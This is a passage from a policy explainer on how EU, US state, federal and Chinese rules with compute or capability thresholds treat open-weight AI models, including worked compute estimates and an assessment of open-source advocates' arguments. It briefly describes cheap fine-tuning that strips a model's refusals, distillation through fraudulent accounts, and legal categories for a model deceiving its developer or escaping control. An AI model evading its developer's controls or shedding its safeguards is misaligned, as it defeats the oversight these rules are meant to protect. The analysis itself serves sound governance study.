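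Such a country could instead buy hosted access from China, which the draft does not restrict. It would then depend on a foreign company's servers again, which is the risk it was trying to guard against. The July talks also show that Chinese officials have at least considered restricting this access. They may offer some countries better terms than others, since the spokesperson promised easier technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Anyone can download an open release, whether or not their country is a member.

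Open models from elsewhere somewhat reduce the dependence on Beijing. France has Mistral Large 4, and Amazon published Ergo in December, though Ergo is less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot could also stop publishing for commercial reasons, without any government order. A country that wants to insure against losing access would do well to store models from several developers and have the hardware ready, since a saved copy of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro is of little use if no data centre in the country can run it.

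## How do laws with compute or capability thresholds treat open weights?

China's draft would restrict the export of any model trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. The European Union and three American states also use training compute to decide which models to regulate, but their laws require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents rather than restricting exports. None of these laws exempts the most powerful open-weight models. The US federal government has a voluntary review that selects models by hacking ability instead of compute, and it reportedly excludes American open-weight models.

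### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$ comes from counting the operations a computer performs for each training token. It performs about two per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token, and about four more per weight to work out how the weights should change. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those count towards $N$.

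Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (1 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

This is just above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ and well below California's $10^{26}$. A model with twice as many weights and five times as much data needs ten times the compute, which puts it above both:

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (1 \times 10^{14}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

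The smaller example roughly resembles Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Kimi may not count as a frontier model under California law, even though it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in British hacking tests.

The formula covers only pre-training, but the laws also count later training. A developer that spends $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations on pre-training and another $2 \times 10^{25}$ on post-training has crossed California's threshold. Outsiders can't easily check such totals, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its weights but can't tell from the file how many tokens the developer trained it on.

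### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, even if the company is in China or the United States. Offering a model for download or through an API counts as putting it on the market.

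Providers must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if they have no establishment there.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must allow people to use, change and redistribute the model, and the Commission adds that the developer may not charge for this. Ergo might not qualify because Amazon released it under its own terms.

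An open licence no longer exempts a model once it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk above $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The EU could therefore use this capability test to cover an efficient open model that falls below the compute threshold.

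A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply only above the threshold, whether the model is open or closed. The open-source exemption therefore removes some paperwork for smaller developers but no safety duties.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. It can argue at the same time that the model isn't among the most advanced. This may help open developers, whose models usually trail the best closed models. The developer of the 100-billion-weight model above could point to closed models that are far more capable. Moonshot would find that harder to argue for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only about three months behind the best closed models. If the Commission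 rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained with $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the threshold is $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or about 6.7 trillion tokens of further training.

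A company that modifies a model often won't know how much compute was used to train the original. In that case, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ if it doesn't (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

Few people who fine-tune a large open model will come near these figures. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens in their attack on filtered models. Training the 100-billion-weight model on the same number of tokens would take $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, less than one twenty-thousandth of the amount that would make the attacker a provider. Someone could remove the model's refusals and post the result on Hugging Face without taking on any of a provider's duties.

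The Commission set a high threshold to protect ordinary companies that adapt models for medicine, finance or marketing. This is sensible because a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records shouldn't have to meet the same obligations as a frontier laboratory. A company that exceeds the threshold needs to document only its own changes and new training data.

### Enforcement in the EU

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would work with developers that had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice and would not treat incomplete compliance as a broken commitment. Özcan and colleagues report that Mistral, France's leading open-weight developer, had committed to the code by July 2025. They note that the code asks open developers to document their models clearly and tell those who build on them about the risks.

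Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after 2 August 2026, so that model got no grace period.

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to apply the law, but they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, so a court could still reject the one-third rule or read the open-source exemption differently.

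### SB 1047, the bill California didn't adopt

California first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047, a much stricter bill. It would have covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Two of its provisions particularly alarmed open developers.

One provision of the bill required a developer to be able to shut a covered model down completely before starting to train it. Early drafts referred to all copies and derivative models, and left unclear whose copies counted. An open developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer, so on a broad reading the bill would have banned open releases of covered models. Legislators later limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. This made it possible for open developers to comply, but many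 developers already saw the bill as an attack on open models.

The other was liability for modified copies, which remained in the final bill. A developer had to take reasonable care that its model wouldn't cause or enable mass casualties or comparable harm. This duty covered versions that other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost more than $10 million. If a criminal had spent $200 removing a model's refusals and then used it in a devastating attack, California's attorney general could have sued the original developer.

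Open developers had good reason to worry, because they would have been held responsible for the conduct of strangers whom they couldn't watch or stop. The bill wouldn't have made them automatically liable, though. A developer that had tested how dangerous its model became after fine-tuning could have argued that it had taken reasonable care. Developers also know how easily other people can remove a model's refusals, so it isn't obviously unfair to expect them to consider this before they publish. But nobody knew how much care a court would find reasonable for a release that can't be reversed.

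Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, objecting that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53 and open releases

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener amended it in 2025 to follow the advice of an expert group that the governor had convened. The group's report strongly emphasised transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 imposes no shutdown duty and no special liability for modified copies.

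California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no exemption for open weights. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes an open release at least as well as hosted access.

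Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one, with details such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. For an open model, these restrictions will mostly be the licence terms. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

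Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

The definition of catastrophic risk, which matters a good deal for open models, covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

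A ransom gang that steered Kimi through an attack step by step might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it did, because people were overseeing the model. The definition would be more likely to cover a gang that let the model attack thousands of companies unsupervised. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest that this second case is becoming realistic, since the model once completed a long simulated attack on its own.

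The law also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form, as long as the source isn't another AI model of this kind. This is a marginal-risk test with an unusual baseline. A developer can argue that its model repeats a textbook, but not that DeepSeek's model already gives the same answer. A series of incremental releases therefore doesn't raise the legal baseline for information.

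California can't block a release under SB 53. A large developer could find that its model gives serious help with biological weapons, publish a summary of that finding and then post the weights, if its own framework allowed it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent, because few companies would want to publish such a summary and then release the weights.

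The law doesn't seem to cover most people who fine-tune an open frontier model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that adds a small amount of training to someone else's model hasn't done that, although the wording on what counts towards the total is somewhat ambiguous.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same definitions as SB 53. New York governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it wasn't specific enough. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state House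 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement to the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
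| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The disclosure statement is a form of registration. Large developers have to name their owners and contacts and help pay for the regulator. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

Open developers can't easily avoid New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which, in the State Senate's text, applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A company selling a hosted service could refuse customers in New York, but an open developer can't stop someone in Brooklyn from downloading its weights and running them. Any frontier model it publishes may therefore end up operating in the state.

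The same law helps open developers on liability. It states that a large developer may still argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. For example, the developer could blame a criminal who had fine-tuned the model. New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, which may help their researchers publish large models.

Illinois adds a yearly audit, in which an independent third party must check whether a large developer has followed the law's rules on its framework and reports, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The auditor checks whether the developer did what it had promised, not whether a model is safe enough to release, so an open developer can pass as easily as a closed one.

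The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model "is deployed plus 5 years". Deployment of a hosted model ends when the company switches off the service. An open model's deployment might end when the company removes its own download link, or it might never end if copies on other sites count.

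Illinois's definition of deployment excludes making a model available mainly for research. A developer could claim that a public release is mainly for research, but this would be hard to defend if anyone could download the model and use it for business. Sharing weights only with selected laboratories would fit the exclusion much better.

### What the revenue test does

All three states set the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million a year and count the revenue of affiliated companies. Amazon easily exceeds that threshold because of its shopping and cloud businesses, however little it earns from Ergo. If it trained Ergo with more than $10^{26}$ operations, it has all the duties of a large developer.

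A start-up could publish an equally capable model and stay below the revenue threshold, partly because giving a model away brings in little money. It would still have to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but it would not need a framework, risk assessments or an audit. In California and New York, the civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules apply only to large developers, so the start-up would face little legal pressure to meet its remaining duties.

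The revenue test is clearly meant to spare small companies costs they can't afford. For hosted models it also tracks risk to some extent, because a company with little revenue usually has few customers. Revenue is a poor guide to risk once weights are published, because millions of people can download a model from a company that earns almost nothing.

California's legislators acknowledged at least part of this problem in the findings of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need more legislation. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the compute and revenue definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider the views of the open-source community, among others.

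### The federal review

The federal government uses an undisclosed capability threshold. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) explains that one was a classified process for deciding which models need attention. The Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security led the work on this process. The other was a voluntary framework under which the government and selected partners could examine such models for up to 30 days before release. Under its express terms, the order creates no mandatory licence or approval.

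On 4 August, officials showed the framework to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that participants told American media the framework covers closed American models whose benchmark results show "state-of-the-art" ability in cybersecurity and hacking. Companies and officials may disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means, though the participants expected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to qualify.

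American open-weight models are reportedly exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, both reported this the day after the meeting. The exemption may be temporary, because 高's sources said the government wouldn't test open-weight models for the time being, and Xinhua adds that they might face review later if their abilities jumped.

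The White House has kept the framework secret, so it's hard to say whether anything has changed since August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished. By then, a coalition from the left and right had asked the White House to release it, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Stan also reports that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the people who most needed to know the terms of the exemption hadn't read them.

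For now, the exemption may make little difference. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was about six months behind the best closed models in general ability when it came out, so it might not have met a state-of-the-art test even without the exemption. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more capable, but the framework covers only American models.

The exemption would matter much more if an American company were about to publish a frontier model. Under the current framework, models are examined only if officials could still restrict them after release.

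The review is also less voluntary for closed developers than its name suggests. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Anthropic's experience in June supports this. A closed developer that skips the review may get an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department. Open developers reportedly face no such review.

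### One model released both ways

Suppose an American company with revenue of $2 billion trains the larger model from the worked examples, using $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. It sells hosted access and also publishes the weights. The model falls under the EU's rules on systemic risk and, from 2027, under all three state laws, with some Illinois duties starting in 2028. The company has the same legal duties for the hosted and open-weight versions, but it can't carry them out equally well for both.

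| Duty | Hosted version | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can meet | Can meet, with more work |
| Published framework | Can meet | Can meet |
| Securing the weights | Can meet | Can meet in part: only until release |
| Monitoring use | Can meet | Cannot meet for private copies |
| Incident reports | Can meet | Can meet in part: only for incidents it learns of |
| Shutdown | Can meet | Cannot meet |

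The EU requires evaluations that include adversarial testing, and the US state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A company can run the same tests on the open and closed versions of a model before release. For the open version, it should also test what the model can do after someone has fine-tuned it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The state laws don't specifically require this. The EU requires providers to assess risks from the use of their models, so a provider would struggle to justify leaving out a risk as obvious as fine-tuning.

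An open developer can publish a framework as easily as a closed one, but it has to be careful about what it promises, because the states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. If it promises to withdraw any model that turns out to be dangerous, it can keep that promise only for the hosted version. It would do better to set a stricter limit on which weights it will publish. A less scrupulous company might try to avoid fines by promising very little.

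The state laws require large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, so this duty ends with publication. The EU requires protection against theft for models with systemic risk. This would be pointless for weights that anyone can download, so under the EU's Code of Practice developers need to secure the weights only until they publish them. The code also exempts closed models less capable than a published one, much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done.

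**Monitoring use.** None of the state laws expressly requires developers to monitor their users. The EU comes closer by requiring providers to track serious incidents and keep assessing risks from use. A provider can do this for its hosted customers, and what it learns may help it guess how people misuse the downloaded version. It can also search public sites for modified copies, but it can't see what anyone does on a private computer.

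The deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer learns of it. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers an incident, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. A developer can therefore comply for its published weights by passing on what it hears from victims, researchers or the press. The states will get far fewer reports from it than from a developer that hosts its model and has its own records.

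Two of the four kinds of incident that the state laws list also make little sense for a published model. One is unauthorised access to the weights that leads to death or injury, but anyone may download them. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which don't exist on a user's machine. The remaining two, loss of control that causes death or injury and actual catastrophic harm, still apply.

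**Shutdown.** No state law now requires a developer to be able to shut its model down. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider of an open-weight model could withdraw its hosted service, but not the copies that people had already downloaded. If the Commission demanded a withdrawal, the provider would have to close the hosted service, which it can supervise, and some of its customers would probably move to downloaded copies, which it can't.

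## Why do open-source advocates oppose capability thresholds, and do their arguments hold?

In the summer of 2026, American companies that build, host or use open-weight models organised to stop Washington from restricting these models, mostly in response to talk of a ban on Chinese ones. No law with thresholds had provoked a campaign this large. But many of the companies' arguments also count against thresholds, and critics of thresholds had used some of them since at least 2024.

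### The letters of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible (Stout, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). Officials also discussed putting Chinese makers of open models on a trade blacklist and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Meanwhile, the administration was defending open-weight models in general (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

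The Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 companies, wrote to President Trump and other officials on 22 July. Its members include the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They wanted strong American open-weight models and continued access to foreign ones, with targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban (HSToday, *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*). One member, the founder Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would make hundreds of companies collapse immediately.

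A joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. Its signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Amazon. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. Anthropic did not sign.

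The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft, though they accepted that unlawful copying of closed models was a legitimate concern. By September, Mozilla was writing that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

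### Who stood to gain

Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them, as Axios points out in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Replit, another signatory, builds its coding service on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the price pressure from Chinese models in an interview for Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Forlini suspects that OpenAI signed partly because it didn't want the government deciding which models companies may offer.

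The closed developers had interests too. OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals while both were planning to go public, according to reporting relayed by The Decoder. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies had warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness.

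On 27 July, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the joint letter in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, which would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals. He called instead for tighter limits on chip sales to China and on large-scale distillation. Both measures would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

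With this much money on every side, motives are a poor guide to who is right.

### Opposition to thresholds, and opposition to limits on publication

A law could require tests for every model above a certain level of capability, whether or not its developer plans to publish the weights. Or it could apply only to publication, for example by requiring a licence before a developer uploads the weights. Someone can consistently accept the first law and oppose the second.

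The July letter is an argument against the second kind of law. It contains nothing about compute or capability thresholds, and its signatories praise openness for allowing "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". Anthropic supports mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with weaker models exempt. A company could sign the letter and also support this testing, but the two positions could conflict over what should happen to an open model that fails.

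Other advocates are hostile to controls more generally. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Axios that he opposed "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture" (*Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Regulatory capture means that big companies shape rules to keep out smaller rivals. The software trade association SIIA (2024) raised a narrower objection, advising the NTIA not to widen the legal category of "dual-use" models on the basis of theoretical capabilities. That position leaves room for a threshold based on measured capabilities.

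The six arguments that come up most often count against different rules:

| Argument | Rules it would count against |
|---|---|
| Compute and benchmark scores track danger poorly | Any rule triggered by those measures, for open and closed models alike |
| Harm depends on use | Duties on developers, as opposed to users and hosts |
| Developers can't answer for strangers' modifications | Liability and shutdown duties for published weights |
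| Compliance costs favour large closed companies | Any rule with high fixed costs |
| Defenders need strong models that they can inspect | Limits on publication |
| Restriction at home helps foreign models | Limits that bind only domestic developers or users |

### How well does compute track capability?

In 2024, the researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and concluded that fixed thresholds were likely to fail.

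Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much of a model's performance compute explains. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon,$$

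where $y$ is the score, $c$ is training compute, $\delta_t$ captures progress shared by all developers in a period, $\nu_j$ is the developer's own advantage and $\varepsilon$ is whatever else is particular to the model. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would take a model from 50% to roughly 69%.

Across 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in score. Even within one company, the more efficient models got about 41 times as much out of their compute as the less efficient ones. But for the best models, researchers attributed 80 to 90% of performance to compute.

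Compute is therefore a fairly good way to find the few most capable models in a given year, but a bad way to catch every model above a fixed level of ability, because later developers reach that level with far less compute. Among major developers, the compute needed for a low MMLU-Pro score (15%, after correcting for lucky guesses) fell about fifty-fold during the study, from $10^{23.1}$ to $10^{21.4}$ operations. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

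### How fast does a fixed threshold age?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using their results on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ and on the quality of its algorithms $b$:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. With their central estimates of $\Delta b = 0.297$ and $k = 0.168$, that factor is about 6.

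At this rate, a developer could match a model that just crosses California's $10^{26}$ threshold using a tenth of the compute about 15 months later. But the estimate of $k$ comes from only three families of Llama models, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. At 50, the same tenfold reduction would take seven months. *The Closing Window* (2026) also gives a wide range of published estimates, from 3 to 60.

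Small developers may benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to the move to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help most in large training runs. This seems to conflict with the big gains that Mertens and colleagues found among small models, though those gains may come more from better data and distillation.

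Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. As an illustration, Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability requiring $10^{26}$ training operations in a model that answers straight away might require only $10^{24}$ with these techniques, though these figures are not measurements. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cautions that many such techniques stop helping after a point, so a model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in the computing used to answer. It also suggests keeping the $10^{26}$ threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps $10^{24}$, for models trained to make good use of extra computing when they answer. Leading models now generally reason at length, so the lower threshold might become the main one in practice.

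### Would benchmarks do better?

Benchmark scores avoid the problem of efficiency, but a model may have seen the questions during training, and leading models soon answer nearly all of them correctly. Ho and colleagues add that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and the computing power allowed for each answer. China's proposed top-ten test would have all of these problems.

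Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that compute is a rough measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) replies that Hooker neglects the purpose a threshold should serve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone, but notes that data-centre operators may be able to verify a developer's compute figures. Toh and Jain would use compute to set a minimum level of scrutiny and rely mainly on tests of dangerous abilities to identify the most dangerous models.

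Legislators can't solve the problem just by lowering the compute threshold. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several kinds of attack with that needed for ordinary work such as protein research, spam filtering and transcribing calls. A threshold low enough to block the attacks would also disrupt a lot of the ordinary work.

Hooker's objection is strong against a law that uses compute as its only trigger, such as California's, which may miss Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is much weaker against using compute to decide which models to test, and it gives no reason to oppose a threshold based on the test results. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) documents continuing disagreement among researchers on these questions. The studies above measure general ability, so they can't settle how compute relates to danger. Settling that would require comparing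 training compute with results on hacking and biology tests for several dozen models, and developers would have to disclose the compute.

### Should rules bind users and hosts instead?

The same model can help one person repair a hospital's network and another break into it. Advocates conclude that governments should regulate the use of models and the companies that provide access to them. Stout argues that these companies can often prevent misuse at the lowest cost, because they see accounts, payments and patterns of requests. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Better account checks might have stopped this collection, which a rule on open weights would not have done.

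Woodward and Rogoyski draw a similar lesson from the break-in at Hugging Face. They think a substantial share of the near-term risk lies in how people deploy and contain models. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for a test and failed to isolate the models properly, and a rule about public release would not prevent this kind of accident.

These are good reasons to regulate deployment. But in both cases a company was running the model and could have been more careful. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to govern models in use and found that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial production. They work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't too skilled. None was adequate against a state running the model itself.

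Stout's own principle arguably supports testing before an open release. When a criminal runs a downloaded copy at home, the developer is the last company that could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. Prosecuting the user afterwards may be enough for fraud, but it is plainly not enough for an attack that kills thousands of people.

So this argument justifies adding rules for hosts and users, but not dropping the rules for developers. It would be more persuasive if almost all serious misuse went through hosted services. Investigators could check this by recording, for each incident, which model the attacker used and whether it ran on a hosted service.

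### Who should answer for modified copies?

The signatories of the July letter admit that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. An open developer can use this admission to argue that liability for modified versions is unfair. Mistral can't supervise a stranger who fine-tunes its model in another country, so on this argument it shouldn't have to pay for what the stranger does. If a company faced unlimited liability for strangers' actions, its only safe choice would be not to publish.

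This argument is convincing against making developers liable for everything, but less convincing against requiring them to test. Before release, a company can measure what an expert attacker would get from its model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It is fair to hold a developer responsible for cheap, predictable changes, but much less fair if somebody spends $20 million giving the model an ability it never had. SB 1047 drew roughly this distinction with its $10 million cut-off, although it imposed liability where a duty to test might have been enough.

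People who modify models could also carry some duties. Ansari cites work by Williams and colleagues, who consider these people an essential part of the chain but would start with voluntary guidance for them and binding duties for the original developers. This order seems practical, since thousands of people may modify a model that one company trained.

It is hard to decide what should count as passing a test. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to prohibit everything that makes open models good. That charge would be fair if regulators demanded safeguards that nobody could remove, because every current open-weight model would fail, but not if they assessed how dangerous a model is without its refusals and how much that adds to what criminals can already get. Amodei didn't commit to either standard in his post. He wrote that testing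 should establish whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it.

Regulators could check whether a testing duty is reasonable. Before a model's release, testers would fine-tune it on a fixed budget and record what it could do. A year later, they would test the variants that people had posted publicly. If the capabilities of most variants fell within the range the testers had predicted, developers could hardly argue that they couldn't have foreseen the effects of other people's modifications.

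### Do compliance costs favour closed companies?

If tests, paperwork and an audit cost a developer $2 million a year, a company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20%. Companies that release open-weight models are more likely to be small, and if they drop out, fewer companies will control the technology. Brookings warns that such concentration risks regulatory capture, with rules that keep new competitors out.

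CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written during the Biden administration, explains why open models might matter to the military. Contractors can compete to maintain software that the Pentagon builds on an open model. With a closed model, the Pentagon depends on the developer for changes, because the developer is unlikely to give the weights to another contractor.

The complaint is strongest when the rules are secret. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warned that showing the White House's unpublished framework only to the largest AI companies put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. ARI generally supports AI regulation, so one can't dismiss the letter as routine opposition to it.

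Thresholds partly address the problem of cost because they exempt most developers. The heavier duties in the American state laws start at $500 million in revenue, and Amodei endorsed proposals that would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. A company that can pay for $10^{26}$ operations can probably also pay an auditor. This gets less reassuring as algorithms improve, because small companies will be able to build dangerous models cheaply, and a threshold based purely on capability would cover them whatever they earned. A government could then pay for the tests itself, as Britain and the United States did for Kimi K3.

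The charge that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules in order to hurt competitors is harder to assess. According to Axios, the two companies backed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic's preferred version, unlike OpenAI's, required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies for breaking the rules. Either version would have bound the company that endorsed it, but a rich company can accept a burden that would ruin a smaller one.

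The worry about compliance costs is reasonable but unproven. The July signatories gave no estimate, and the cost must depend heavily on the rule. The New York and Illinois laws will soon provide some evidence. If companies just over the revenue threshold stop publishing weights while closed companies of the same size carry on, the advocates will have been right about cost.

### Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

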